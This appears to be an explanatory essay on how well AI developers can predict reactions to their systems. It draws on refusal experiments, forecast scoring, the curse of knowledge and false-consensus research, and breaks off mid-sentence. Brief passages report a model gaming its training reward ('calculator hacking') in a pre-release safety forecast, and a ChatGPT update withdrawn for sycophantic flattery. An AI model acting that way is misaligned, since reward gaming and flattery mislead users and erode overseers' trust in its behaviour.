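# Can AI developers predict how users and evaluators will respond to their systems?

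## What developers try to predict, and how a prediction is scored

Developers, meaning the people and companies that build, train or release artificial intelligence (AI) systems, choose a chatbot's tone, warnings and limits before most users see them, and each choice rests on some belief about how those users will react. Such a belief becomes a forecast when the developer states it beforehand in a form that people's later behaviour can confirm or refute. Psychologists and economists have studied for decades how well people forecast one another, but there is little research on AI developers in particular, so much of what follows comes from neighbouring fields.

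Suppose a team is about to release a chatbot for health questions and wants it to decline, and say why, when the evidence is too sparse or contradictory. One member expects users to respect the honesty, and another expects them to leave for a rival that answers everything. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a similar case in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. In their experiment, 599 people each had 18 exchanges with an AI system on everyday subjects such as health, law and finance. Some answers were correct and some were plausible but false, and four of the five versions of the system also refused some questions. Contrary to the first prediction, people liked the correct answers best, the false ones next and the refusals least, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate. Giving a reason made refusals more satisfying when they were rare, but not when they were frequent.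 People also did not judge the remaining answers of a system that sometimes refused to be more accurate than those of a system that never did.

### Whose response, and which response

The health team has at least three audiences. Users are the people who use the finished system. Raters are people a developer pays or recruits to compare or score outputs, often to supply training data. Outside evaluators are independent people or organizations that test a system or review the developer's safety claims. These groups might react differently to the same refusal. A user with a sore throat wants to know what to do about it, while a rater only has to mark the better of two replies. An evaluator might count the refusal as good practice, or as a failure to help someone who needed it.

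A prediction also needs to specify which kind of response it covers. Preference is which of two replies a person picks. Understanding is whether they can work out what the system does and why, and reliance is whether they act on what it tells them. Acceptance is whether they are willing to keep using a feature, approve of it or put up with it. An outside evaluator's response is usually a judgment about safety, which may have little to do with any of these.

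Good advice can fail simply because users don't accept it. In *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026), a study in urban India, participants repeatedly equated a chatbot's advice to rest with doing nothing, and some saw no value in a consultation without a prescription. In *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of mental health conversations, users described feeling insulted and watched when a chatbot wrongly treated their request as risky. Developers who predicted only whether the reply was medically sound, or only whether it was safe, would have missed both reactions.

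A person can also like an explanation without understanding it. For example, a user might find it clear and considerate when the health bot declines a question about a supplement "because the studies conflict". But if she is then shown five new questions and asked which of them the bot will decline, she may do no better than before she read the explanation. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 200 people and a program that labels the sentiment of text. Explanations changed how predictable the program felt, but not how often people predicted its output correctly. Adding randomness to the program made people's predictions worse without changing how predictable it felt. A team that predicts "users will find the explanation helpful" and then checks a satisfaction score therefore learns how users feel about the explanation,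 but not whether they understand it.

What people say they prefer is also an unreliable guide to what they choose. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), people believed that urgency decided when they wanted AI to draft an email, but their choices depended on how much effort the email would take. A developer who correctly predicted their stated views would have been wrong about their behaviour, so developers need to specify which of the two they are forecasting.

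### Two steps in one forecast

To predict whether users will accept a system, developers must also predict how it will behave. The health team, for example, must predict how often the bot will decline a request and how people will react when it does.

Suppose a team expects its bot to decline 5% of questions, and expects 20% of those refusals to annoy the person asking. The team is then predicting annoyance on 1% of questions (0.05 × 0.20). After release, the bot declines 15% of questions and 40% of refusals annoy people, so the true figure is 6%. The error about the bot alone would have made it 3%, and the error about people alone would have made it 2%. Because the two errors multiply, the forecast is too low by a factor of six. Errors can also cancel out. If the bot had declined only 2.5% of questions and 40% of refusals had annoyed people, the true figure would have been 1%, and the forecast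 would have been correct even though both estimates behind it were wrong.

This arithmetic is probably too simple for real cases, because the steps interact. In the experiment by Nahar and colleagues, the value of an explanation depended on how often the system refused. A team that underestimates the refusal rate will therefore also tend to misjudge how users react to each refusal, even if it is right about how they would react at the rate it expected.

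Developers have started to score their predictions of how their models will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a method from OpenAI. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They used the share of replies showing a given kind of misbehaviour to forecast its rate after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed forecasts in 20 categories before they looked at the outcomes. Across that release and two earlier ones, predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But in the worst miss for GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 of "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward, and the actual rate was 35.2.

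These forecasts cover what the model will do, not how anyone will feel about it. The method also samples a single reply, so it may miss how users and a model adapt to each other over a conversation, as Williams and colleagues note.

Without such tools, predictions at the first step can be wrong. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), members of the public wrote the standing instructions for an emotional-support chatbot and predicted its personality. They misjudged 11 of 15 traits. This is weak evidence about professionals, because the participants were lay people, the model was small, and the study scored predictions against the model's internal activity rather than its conversations.

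### Preference, agreement and forecast

Discussions of whether developers are "out of touch" tend to confuse three things. A developer's preference is what she would choose, agreement is how often other people choose the same thing, and a forecast is her prediction of what they will choose.

A developer can predict users' preferences without sharing them. She may like terse refusals but know that most users want a sentence of sympathy first, and so predict their choices almost perfectly. A developer who does share users' tastes can predict their choices by consulting her own, without any insight into other people, but her forecasts will fail once the product reaches users with different tastes.

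Surveys that compare AI professionals with everyone else measure how much the two groups agree, not how well the professionals can predict other people's answers. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) surveyed 76 academics and industry practitioners and 212 members of the public, and found that 31% of practitioners and 4% of the public favoured letting companies train models on copyrighted material without consent. A practitioner who favoured it could still have predicted that hardly anyone outside the field would agree. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic staff and 39% of US adults expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but those percentages don't measure how well staff could have guessed the public's answer. Figures on how often AI researchers and hired raters pick the same answer also measure agreement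 rather than prediction.

### Scoring a forecast by hand

Suppose the health team tries four versions of its bot on 100 users each and forecasts how many will still be using it after a month. The numbers are invented.

| Version | Forecast | Result | Error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines without a reason | 40% | 55% | 15 |
| Declines with a reason | 80% | 70% | 10 |
| Declines with a reason and a nurse's phone number | 90% | 75% | 15 |
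| Answers, with a warning | 65% | 80% | 15 |

The team's average error is 13.75 points, which should be compared with the error of a simple guess. If the team's previous product kept 70% of its users, predicting 70% in every row would have missed by 15, 0, 5 and 10 points, an average of 7.5, so the team would have been more accurate had it reused the old figure.

The team did better at ranking. The four versions make six pairs, and the team put four of the six in the right order, while the flat guess could not rank the versions at all. Both mistakes involve the version that answers with a warning, which the team placed third but which came first. The ranking matters more than the average error for a team that only has to choose one version. This team would release the version with the nurse's number and keep 75% of users, when the version with the warning would have kept 80%.

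A forecaster can predict fairly well which tasks will take longer and still be wrong about whether a tool saves time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked 16 experienced programmers to forecast how long each of their tasks would take with and without AI tools. The forecasts tracked the actual times fairly well, with correlations of 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. But the programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and it increased their time by 19%. The tools are long out of date, but the difference between ranking tasks and judging an overall effect is still relevant.

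Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often she is right. If she makes many predictions with 80% confidence, about 80% of them should come true. Four forecasts are far too few to check this.

Some forecasts are about individuals rather than percentages. Say the team also named, person by person, who would keep using the version that declines with a reason. It named 80 of the 100 users as stayers. In the event 70 stayed, 62 of them from the team's list, and 12 of the 20 whom it expected to leave did leave. The team was right about 74 people, an agreement rate of 0.74. (The agreement rate is the share of cases in which two people, or a person and a model, make the same choice; here it compares the team's list with what users did.)

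Much of that is luck. Someone who named 80 users at random would match the outcome in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62 of cases. Chance-corrected agreement takes this out:

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.74 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.32

The team's predictions achieved about a third of the possible improvement over chance. A forecaster who predicted that everyone would stay would have an agreement rate of 0.70 but a corrected score of zero.

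Simple baselines are hard to beat in real studies too. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), a simple model built on everyone's pooled choices correctly predicted which of two AI replies a person would rank higher in 65.6% of cases. When the model also used what that person had said they wanted, the figure was 65.5%. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with the assumption that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was under the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall, and it helped mainly where rates changed a lot.

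### What would count as direct evidence

In a direct test, AI developers would write down, before release, how they expect users, raters or outside evaluators to respond, and researchers would compare those forecasts with what happened. Researchers would also ask lay people the same questions, to learn whether building AI systems helps or hurts prediction. The test would include a simple baseline too, for the reason the health team's "70%" shows.

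No published study seems to do all of this for users' responses, though one could have gone unnoticed in the product-research literature. Companies may well have unpublished records.

The closest evidence is four years old and concerns predictions about colleagues rather than users. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots, for their views on 32 disputed statements and to guess what share of their peers agreed with each. The analysis covers 327 active researchers, about a fifth of them in industry. Their guesses were accurate on some famous controversies. For example, they guessed that 49% of peers thought a language model trained only on text could in some sense understand language, and 51% did. But they guessed that 47% thought scaling up existing methods would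 solve practically any important problem in the field, when only 17% did. More confident respondents were not reliably more accurate. Those who called themselves completely confident missed by 20.9 points on average, while the slightly confident, who did best, missed by 18.5.

Michael and colleagues set no baseline, but their published percentages are enough to calculate a rough one. On the 17 statements in the first four parts of the survey, a respondent who always guessed 50% would have missed by about 14.5 points on average. The comparison is loose because the respondents' own averages cover the whole survey. Still, it gives little reason to think that these experts could predict opinion even in their own field better than someone who always guessed 50%.

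Becker and colleagues come closer to studying developers at work, because their forecasters included 54 machine learning experts, some of them from leading AI companies. These experts, who were offered money for accuracy, predicted that AI tools would cut the programmers' time by 38%. A group of 34 economics experts predicted 39%, so knowing how AI works gave no visible advantage. But the forecasts were about the tools' effect on speed, not whether programmers would accept them (many evidently liked them), and the comparison was with economists rather than lay people.

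### Why public surprises mislead

News coverage can mislead as a substitute for direct tests of developers' predictions, because failures are more likely to be reported than successes. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it flattered and agreed with people too much, although users had seemed to like it in an A/B test, a trial that gives randomly chosen users different versions. OpenAI's public post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), mentions five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year, but the company wrote it because one update went wrong.

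Correct predictions seldom make news, so press coverage can greatly overstate how often developers are wrong. Suppose developers predict the public's reaction correctly for 45 of 50 launches, and reporters cover four of the five wrong predictions and one of the correct ones. A reader who counts the coverage will conclude that developers are wrong 80% of the time, when the true figure is 10%. The count also omits features that a team dropped because it feared a bad reaction, and nobody learns whether that fear was justified.

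The forecasts in these stories are also usually recollections. OpenAI put on record that it had expected "a fairly subtle update" only after the outcome was known. The claim is believable, but the forecast is too vague to score. Public episodes can show that a certain kind of mistake happens, and sometimes how. Estimating how often it happens also requires a record of the forecasts that came true.

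## How knowing a system distorts guesses about people who do not know it

A chatbot's developers know why it declines certain questions, what each warning is meant to convey, and which kinds of answers tend to be wrong. Most users know none of this. To predict how users will respond, developers have to reason as if they didn't know it either, and decades of experiments suggest that people find this hard. This problem is usually called the curse of knowledge, the tendency of better-informed people to overestimate what less-informed people know or will conclude.

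### A weight between two judgments

Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, put the idea into a formula:

guess about the uninformed = w × informed judgment + (1 − w) × uninformed judgment

The uninformed judgment is the conclusion people reach without the extra knowledge, and the informed judgment is the one they would reach with it. The bias weight, w, normally falls between 0, where someone ignores her private knowledge, and 1, where she guesses as if everybody shared it.

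Suppose a designer writes a warning for the health chatbot, and 40% of newcomers understand it (the numbers are invented). She would expect 90% to understand it if they knew what she knows about the system. If she weights the two figures equally (w = 0.5), her forecast is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%. Out of 10,000 newcomers, she expects 3,500 to misread the warning, but 6,000 do.

Her error is 25 points, which is w times the gap between the two judgments. If her background knowledge made little difference to her judgment of the warning, so that the informed figure was 50%, the same w would produce an error of 5 points. Under this model, errors are therefore largest for features that are hard to understand without inside knowledge.

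The bias can also lead her to choose the wrong version. Suppose the alternative is a vaguer warning in plain words, which 60% of newcomers understand. Background knowledge does little to clarify a vague sentence, so she would expect only 66% to understand it if everyone knew what she knows. She then forecasts 63% for the plain warning and 65% for the technical one, so she releases the technical one, which only 40% of newcomers understand.

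The curse can also make forecasts too low. Suppose the designer knows that the bot often invents its sources. If 80% of newcomers would trust an answer with a citation, but only 20% would if they knew about the invented sources, then w = 0.5 gives a forecast of 50%. She underestimates how many newcomers will trust the unreliable citations. Camerer and colleagues similarly expect experts who price goods for the public to price good products too high and bad ones too low, because the experts expect buyers to notice quality that buyers can't see.

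An ideal forecaster has w = 0. This may seem odd, since more information usually makes for a better forecast. But the designer is trying to predict what newcomers will conclude, and newcomers can't use facts they don't have. In symbols, let X be some unknown quantity, I₀ the newcomers' information and I₁ the designer's, which includes everything in I₀ and more. The newcomers' best estimate of X is E(X | I₀). The law of iterated expectations, a standard result in probability theory, then says:

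E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = E(X | I₀)

The designer has all the facts the newcomers have, so she can work out their estimate, and her extra knowledge gives her no reason to adjust it.

This only holds if the developer knows everything the newcomers know, which is often false for AI products. A nurse who consults a health bot knows things about her patients and her working day that the developer doesn't, so the developer could set her own knowledge aside perfectly and still be wrong about how the nurse will respond.

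### Guessing other people's forecasts

Camerer and colleagues tested the model with company earnings. They gave 51 students at the Wharton business school short reports on eight real but little-known companies. Each report covered the company's earnings through 1979 and its prospects for 1980. The students forecast each company's 1980 earnings per share and earned a dollar for each forecast within 10% of the true figure.

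Other students then saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings added, and guessed the average forecast of the first group, who hadn't seen that figure. An unbiased guesser would have ignored the actual earnings.

Some of these informed students also traded, in two groups of nine. They bought and sold assets that paid a dividend equal to the uninformed group's average forecast, so traders whose guesses leaned toward the real earnings would tend to pay or accept the wrong price. They wrote down their guesses before, between and after two trading periods for each company. Another 32 students, from the University of Chicago's business school, guessed without trading, and 13 of them learned the right answer after each guess while 19 did not.

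Market prices settled between the first group's forecasts and the real earnings, and the data clearly ruled out both w = 0 and w = 1. Guesses by students who didn't trade were also biased toward the real earnings. Camerer and colleagues plot the average bias for each company but give no overall figure, so the experiment doesn't provide a standard value of w to use elsewhere. To check that the task itself wasn't causing the bias, they had 31 other students guess the first group's forecasts without seeing the real earnings. Those guesses scattered around the right answers with no consistent bias.

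One of the reports suggests how the bias might arise. Diamond Shamrock, a chemicals company, earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The report mentioned that an acquisition had cut the 1979 figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. That remark stands out to a reader who already knows the 1980 earnings, because it explains almost exactly the difference between the two years. She may then assume that everyone else noticed it and adjusted for it, even though it is one detail among many to someone who doesn't know the 1980 figure.

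Telling students the right answer after each guess made no measurable difference to their bias. Trading seemed to help. The traders' final guesses showed about half as much bias as the guesses of students who never traded, though the reduction was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. The traders also came from a different university and guessed three times per company, so trading may not account for all of the difference.

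Camerer and colleagues suggest that the less biased traders roughly knew they were less biased and were more active, which moved prices and gave the others something to learn from. The data support this only weakly, since about 56% of bids, offers and acceptances came from traders who were less biased than the median. Product teams rarely trade on their forecasts, so the larger bias of the people who guessed alone is probably the better comparison for them.

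### Paying for knowledge that hurts

The students in the 1989 study could not choose whether to see the earnings. If people with a choice realized that such knowledge hurt their predictions, they could avoid it or let somebody else predict. Loewenstein, Moore and Weber tested whether people do this in *Misperceiving the value of information in predicting the performance of others* (2006).

In their first experiment, 14 students had up to 600 seconds to solve a puzzle that required a sudden insight, and they averaged 422 seconds. Another 99 students each predicted how long one of the solvers would take. Those who had been given the solution predicted 216 seconds on average, and those who hadn't predicted 281. If a person who knows the solution needs no time, the difference implies that w was about 0.23, or (281 − 216) / 281.

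Most of the error, however, was present even among predictors who did not know the solution. Their guesses were 141 seconds too low, and knowing the solution added another 65 seconds to the error. The payment rule may explain part of the error the two groups shared. Predictors earned a cent for every second they predicted, but nothing if they overshot the solver's actual time, so a cautious person had a reason to guess low. Eight of the 14 solvers also never finished. If the average counts each of them at the full 600 seconds, the six who succeeded took only about 185 seconds. In that case, the predictions were fairly close for the people who solved the puzzle, and most of the error came from underestimating the time of those who didn't.

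Another 53 students, the "choosers", could tie their own pay to a predictor who knew the solution or to one who did not. They expected predictors who knew the solution to earn more, $3.43 against $2.77, and 33 of the 53 picked one. Those predictors actually earned less, $1.46 against $1.77. The choosers who picked them also earned less, but with only 14 solvers, the result depended heavily on how people were paired. When Loewenstein and colleagues simulated other pairings, the choosers who picked informed predictors came out ahead about a quarter of the time. The majority for informed predictors was also only marginally distinguishable from an even split. The puzzle experiment is decent evidence that knowing a solution lowers predictions, and weaker evidence that people systematically choose the worse predictor.

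The second experiment used three clips, each alternating between two nearly identical pictures with a white flash in between. In one clip, a helicopter's shadow appeared in only one of the pictures. Such differences are obvious once someone points them out but hard to spot otherwise, and only 20% of the uninformed viewers found them. The 66 participants predicted what share of uninformed classmates would find the difference, and earned up to $10 for an accurate prediction. For one of the clips, each participant could give up 50 cents to learn the difference before predicting.

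| What the participant knew | Average prediction | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Not told the difference | 30% | $1.21 |
| Told the difference | 58% | $0.45 |
| Could pay to learn it, and declined | 35% | $1.49 |
| Paid to learn it | 55% | $0 |

Here the bias was larger. If everyone who knows the difference can see it, the informed figure is 100%, and the rise from 30% to 58% implies that w was about 0.4. Almost a third of the participants (19 of 66) paid for the information, and none of them earned anything from their predictions. (The last two rows compare people who sorted themselves, so the gap between them might partly reflect what kind of person opens the envelope.)

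Even the thirteen participants who spotted the difference without help overestimated how many others would. They had experienced how hard it was to find, but they predicted that 63% of their classmates would see it. Those who failed to spot it predicted 22%, which was almost exactly right. The overestimate may be partly projection, in which people use themselves as evidence about others. But it also suggests that a developer who struggled for a week to understand her model's behaviour may not remember, once she understands it, how puzzling it looks to others.

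### Does feedback cure it?

In a third experiment, Loewenstein and colleagues gave 59 students six chances to choose between predictors from the picture experiment. Choosing an informed predictor, one who had known the difference, cost 10 cents. After each choice, the students saw that predictor's guess and what it had earned, and from the third round on they also saw the true share of viewers who had spotted the change. The share of students choosing informed predictors rose from 22% in the first round to 37% in the second, then fell to 19% by the sixth.

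Loewenstein and colleagues read this as evidence that experience and feedback help, and the fall from the third round onward was statistically significant. But the last figure is barely below the first, and there was no significant trend across all six rounds. Everyone also received the extra feedback at the same point, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of practice.

This still seems to conflict with the 1989 study, where feedback had no effect. The results probably differ because people had to learn different things. In 1989, students had to correct their own guesses, and every guess was about a new company. Learning that the first group had been less optimistic than expected about one company was little help with the next, where the real earnings might be on the other side of the forecast. In the hiring experiment, students only had to learn which kind of predictor to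 trust, and the options were the same in every round. People can learn that predictors who have seen the answer do badly without getting better at predicting after they have seen it themselves.

Some earlier auctions fit this explanation. Loewenstein and colleagues recount that Camerer offered 18 people the chance to buy the harmful earnings figures from the 1989 experiment. Most were willing to pay at first, but after the fourth round very few were, and some wanted to be paid to accept the information.

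The 1989 result could also be noisy, because it compares 13 people with 19. For one company the group with feedback was clearly less biased, and for a couple of others it was somewhat more biased. A modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

Feedback at work is usually worse than in either experiment. The students wrote down their guesses and soon saw the right answers. Product teams often do neither, and people who learn an outcome tend to believe they expected it all along. Camerer and colleagues treat this hindsight bias as another case of the same problem, in which the less-informed person is one's earlier self. They argue that it makes learning harder, because forecasters who misremember their forecasts as nearly right see no error to learn from.

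### Overestimating how well a message gets across

Developers also have to predict whether people will understand what they write, such as a warning or the reason for a refusal. The best-known demonstration of how knowledge distorts such predictions is an unpublished 1990 study by Elizabeth Newton, which Collins describes in *Asymmetric information and the curse of knowledge*. "Tappers" chose from 25 well-known songs and tapped out the rhythm for a listener. They predicted that listeners would name half of the songs, but listeners named 3 out of 120. The tappers presumably heard the melody in their heads as they tapped, while the listeners heard only the taps.

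Tapping is an extreme case, because it removes almost all the information in a song. Keysar and Henly (2002) studied ordinary speech in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*. The Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, reported that 40 pairs, mostly undergraduates, worked through 16 ambiguous sentences such as "Angela killed the man with the gun". The speaker tried to convey one meaning, the listener chose between the possible meanings, and the speaker then estimated whether the listener had understood.

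Speakers thought they had been understood 72% of the time, but the true figure was 61%. *Illusion of Transparency*, an essay on this line of research from Read the Sequences, reports that speakers believed they had been understood in 46% of the cases where listeners misunderstood, and doubted it in only 12% of the cases where listeners understood. Out of 100 sentences, speakers would mistake about 18 failures for successes and about 7 successes for failures.

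Another of Keysar and Henly's results doesn't fit the simple formula. They played recordings of the sentences to 37 other people, who knew what each speaker had meant. Because these overhearers shared the speakers' private knowledge, the formula gives no reason to expect less bias from them. Yet they estimated that listeners had understood 56% of the time, slightly below the true figure. Knowing the meaning was evidently not enough to produce the bias. Keysar and Henly attribute it to the act of speaking. In their account, speakers know which words they stressed and where they paused, and overestimate how much those cues help. If the same is true of writing, a colleague who knows what a chatbot's warning means, but didn't write it, may judge its clarity better than its author.

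The speakers had been warned that the sentences were ambiguous, but the University of Chicago Chronicle reports that they still thought their intonation had made the meaning clear. The listeners couldn't reliably correct them, because they were as confident when they had misunderstood as when they had understood.

Carter, Epley and colleagues, in *The closeness-communication bias*, found that people overestimated how well they had communicated more when they spoke to a friend or spouse than when they spoke to a stranger. They argue that people keep track of a stranger's different perspective because they know they have to, but are less careful to do so with a friend. By this reasoning, developers might think more carefully about what strangers understand than about what close colleagues understand, though the study's participants were not designing products.

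Professionals make similar mistakes when the stakes are high. The University of Chicago's *All research*, a list of studies, describes hospital interns handing over their patients at the end of a shift. For 60% of the patients, the arriving intern did not identify as most important what the departing intern considered most important. The interns still rated the handovers highly. Both sides had medical training, so they had much more in common than a developer and a typical user do.

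### Experts predicting beginners

The experiment closest to product design is probably Pamela Hinds's 1999 study of how well experts predict beginners' performance. According to Loewenstein and colleagues, one of its main results was that experts in using a telephone headset were worse than people with intermediate experience at predicting how long novices would need to learn the basics. OpenSesame, which sells online training, describes the device as a cell phone and the tasks as ones such as saving and erasing a voicemail message. It says that the more expert people were, the more they underestimated the time a beginner would need.

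Hinds tried two ways of correcting the experts, and neither made their predictions more accurate. One was to have them think back to when they were learning the skill, and the other was to give them a list of problems that beginners commonly run into.

The experts broke the task into as many steps as the beginners did, so they hadn't forgotten what it involved. But they apparently couldn't judge how difficult each step would be for someone who had never done it. This may explain why the list of problems didn't help. An expert can read that beginners get lost in the voicemail menu, agree, and still not know whether this delays them by ten seconds or five minutes.

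The result for intermediate users complicates any simple rule that less knowledge is better. Someone with no experience of a device doesn't know what the task involves, and someone with a great deal has lost touch with what makes it hard. A developer looking for a person to judge a new feature might do best with somebody who learned it last month. (Which methods work in product development is a separate question, taken up later.)

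Loewenstein and colleagues connect these findings to product manuals. They cite a report that half of the high-technology gadgets customers return as faulty are in perfect working order, and suggest that the people who know a product best may be the wrong people to explain it. The figure doesn't show that the designers were overconfident, because a company may know its product is confusing and sell it anyway.

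### When knowledge helps, and where the evidence is weak

Whether knowing the answer worsens predictions about other people depends on the task. The puzzles and pictures in the 2006 experiments had solutions that look obvious afterwards, and Loewenstein and colleagues caution against generalizing from them too widely. They point to earlier research on trivia questions, where knowing the answer often improves these predictions because a person who learns a surprising answer realizes that few others will know it.

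In *The "curse of knowledge" when predicting others' knowledge*, Tullis and Feder had people study trivia questions over several rounds and estimate what share of novices would know each answer. Learning the answers made the estimates worse. Tullis and Feder argue that this happened because learning removes useful cues, not because people relied too heavily on their own knowledge. For instance, before someone has studied a question, the effort of trying to answer it is a sign that it is hard. Once she has memorized the answer, it comes to mind at once, so she can no longer use that effort to judge the question's difficulty.

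If developers give their own knowledge too much weight, someone who has measured that weight, w, can correct their forecasts with arithmetic. For example, if w is 0.5 and the informed figure is 90%, a designer who forecasts 65% must have started from 40%. But if their knowledge has erased the cues that distinguish hard features from easy ones, no correction can recover those cues, and developers need new evidence from people who still find the features hard.

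Some versions of the effect have also turned out to be smaller than first reported. Birch and Bloom reported in 2007 that adults' own knowledge distorts their reasoning about a person with a false belief, a classic difficulty for young children. *Replication of study 'The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs'* (Abutto, 2023) calls the study "seminal". But Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt repeated the task several times and estimated in 2014 that the effect is much smaller than in the original study. The earnings and picture experiments used different tasks, so this doesn't undermine them, but it is a reason not to expect the same w everywhere. The rough values from the 2006 experiments already differ by almost a factor of two, even though the same research team ran them with similar students.

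Applying w to AI developers is an inference, because most participants in these experiments were students who had known a fact for a few minutes and stood to win a few dollars. Developers live with their systems for months or years, which could strengthen the bias, as it seems to have done for Hinds's experts. They can also watch real users, which the students couldn't do. Camerer and colleagues doubt that professionals would do much better than their students, because feedback in a laboratory is quicker and clearer than in most jobs. The machine learning experts in the study by Becker and colleagues forecast working speed, not what a newcomer would understand, so their forecasts don't show whether developers are more or less biased than the students.

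Knowing an AI product well probably helps a developer predict what it will do, but makes it harder to predict how users will judge it. A developer who knows that a health chatbot will decline 15% of questions, rather than 5%, has a much better starting point for predicting complaints. If she also knows that it declines because the medical studies conflict, she may find its refusals reasonable and expect users to agree. But users who haven't read the studies may see only that the chatbot won't answer.

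## When developers take their own preferences as typical

Suppose every user of a health chatbot had read the same medical studies as its developer. They would all know that the evidence on a supplement conflicts, but some would still want the bot to recommend a dose. The developer would rather hear "nobody knows" than a guess, and she might expect users to feel the same way. This mistake is projection, because she treats her own preference as evidence of theirs. The curse of knowledge can't explain it, because the users know the evidence as well as she does.

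The two errors have different remedies. A better explanation may help users who dislike a refusal because they don't know the reason for it, but it won't help those who understand the reason and want an answer anyway. A team could find out which problem it has by explaining the refusal fully to some users, checking that they understood, and then asking whether they would keep the refusal.

### The sandwich board experiment

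Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The “False Consensus Effect”*, ran the classic experiments on projection. In one, they asked 80 Stanford undergraduates to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board, which read "Eat at Joe's" for half of the students and "Repent" for the other half. Students could refuse and still get course credit. Each student decided privately and then estimated what share of the others would agree to wear the board.

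| Sign | Students who agreed | Estimate by those who agreed | Estimate by those who refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat at Joe's | 70% | 61% | 43% |
| Repent | 50% | 64% | 23% |
| Both signs | 60% | 62% | 33% |

Students who agreed to wear a sign expected most people to agree, and those who refused expected most people to refuse. This "false consensus" effect is a difference between groups, in which people who make a choice think it is more common than people who reject it do. Despite the name, people don't always overestimate how many others share their choice. The students who agreed to wear the "Eat at Joe's" sign estimated that 61% would agree, when the true figure was 70%. Someone who knows she is in a minority can also show the effect, if she thinks the minority is larger than other people do.

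Those who refused also made larger errors. They underestimated how many would agree by 27 points for each sign, while those who agreed were off by 9 points for one sign and about 14 for the other.

In another of the experiments, 80 students described themselves on 34 points and estimated how many other students fitted each description. The effect went in the expected direction on 32 of the 34, though many of the differences were small. It was absent or negligible for everyday activities such as playing tennis, and largest for expectations about public events. For example, students who expected a woman to join the US Supreme Court within a decade estimated that 63% of students expected it too, while those who didn't expect it put the figure at 35%. Predictions about what AI will be able to do by 2030 are also expectations of this kind.

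Ross and colleagues also asked the sandwich board students to rate the personalities of one person who had agreed and one who had refused. Students who had refused drew stronger conclusions about the person who agreed, as if only that choice needed explaining. Students who had agreed showed a slight tendency the other way. If developers reason like this, a developer who likes her bot's refusals may blame a complaint about them on the user's impatience, when she should count it as evidence of what users want.

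### Why one's own opinion is evidence

In 1989 the psychologist Robyn Dawes reexamined these data and argued that the students had reason to think their own choices were common. Vanberg (2019), in *A short note on the rationality of the false consensus effect*, illustrates the argument with two tourists choosing between two unfamiliar foods. The first tourist thinks food A looks better. His own reaction is the only evidence he has about what the other tourist will choose, so he should use it.

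Vanberg's model shows how much weight it deserves. Suppose that one of the two foods appeals to 80% of people, and that A and B are equally likely to be the popular one. A tourist who prefers A should conclude that A is the popular food with a probability of 80%. The chance that the other tourist also prefers A is then:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

By the same reasoning, a tourist who prefers B should estimate a 0.32 chance that the other tourist prefers A. The two estimates differ by 36 percentage points, although neither tourist has made a mistake.

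In other cases a forecaster has no idea how common a response is, and regards every share from 0% to 100% as equally likely. A standard result in probability theory, Laplace's rule of succession, then gives the best estimate after she has seen some number of people respond:

(number who said yes + 1) / (number of people + 2)

If the only person she has observed is herself, the estimate is 2/3 when she said yes and 1/3 when she said no. The students' averages in the sandwich board experiment, 62% and 33%, are close to this. They reasoned about as well as someone who knew only her own reaction could reason about Stanford students. But they also knew other things about their fellow students, and that shared knowledge should have brought the two groups' estimates closer together.

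Dawes (1999) later explained the general point in terms of correlation. A given person is, by definition, more likely to have a common response than a rare one. Correlation is symmetric, so a response that she has is also more likely to be common.

Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested whether people rely too much on their own attitudes when predicting other people's. Each participant predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average fellow student at their graduate school, or their own spouse. Hoch calculated how much weight each participant should have given to their own attitudes and found that 65% would have been more accurate if they had relied on them more. Participants had other information about their targets but seemed to have trouble picking out the useful parts and applying them consistently.

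The share of people who projected too much depended heavily on whom they were predicting. It was 16% for those predicting their peers, 24% for spouses, and 63% for consumers. A developer who builds a coding tool for other programmers is probably much like the students who predicted their peers, and may do well to trust her own taste. If she builds a chatbot for the general public, she is closer to the students who predicted consumers.

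Suppose a developer predicts whether most users will want each of ten features by assuming that they share her preferences. If she agrees with the majority on eight features, she gets eight predictions right without any research, but if she agrees on only four, she gets fewer right than she could expect from tossing a coin.

### Projecting more than the evidence allows

Some projection is reasonable, so psychologists needed a way to tell when people project too much. In *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, Krueger and Clement (1994) asked 122 Brown University students whether they agreed with each of 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, and then what share of adults would agree with it. They checked whether each student's errors were related to the student's own answers. A student who projects by the right amount will still make errors, but she won't systematically overestimate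 agreement with the statements she agrees with.

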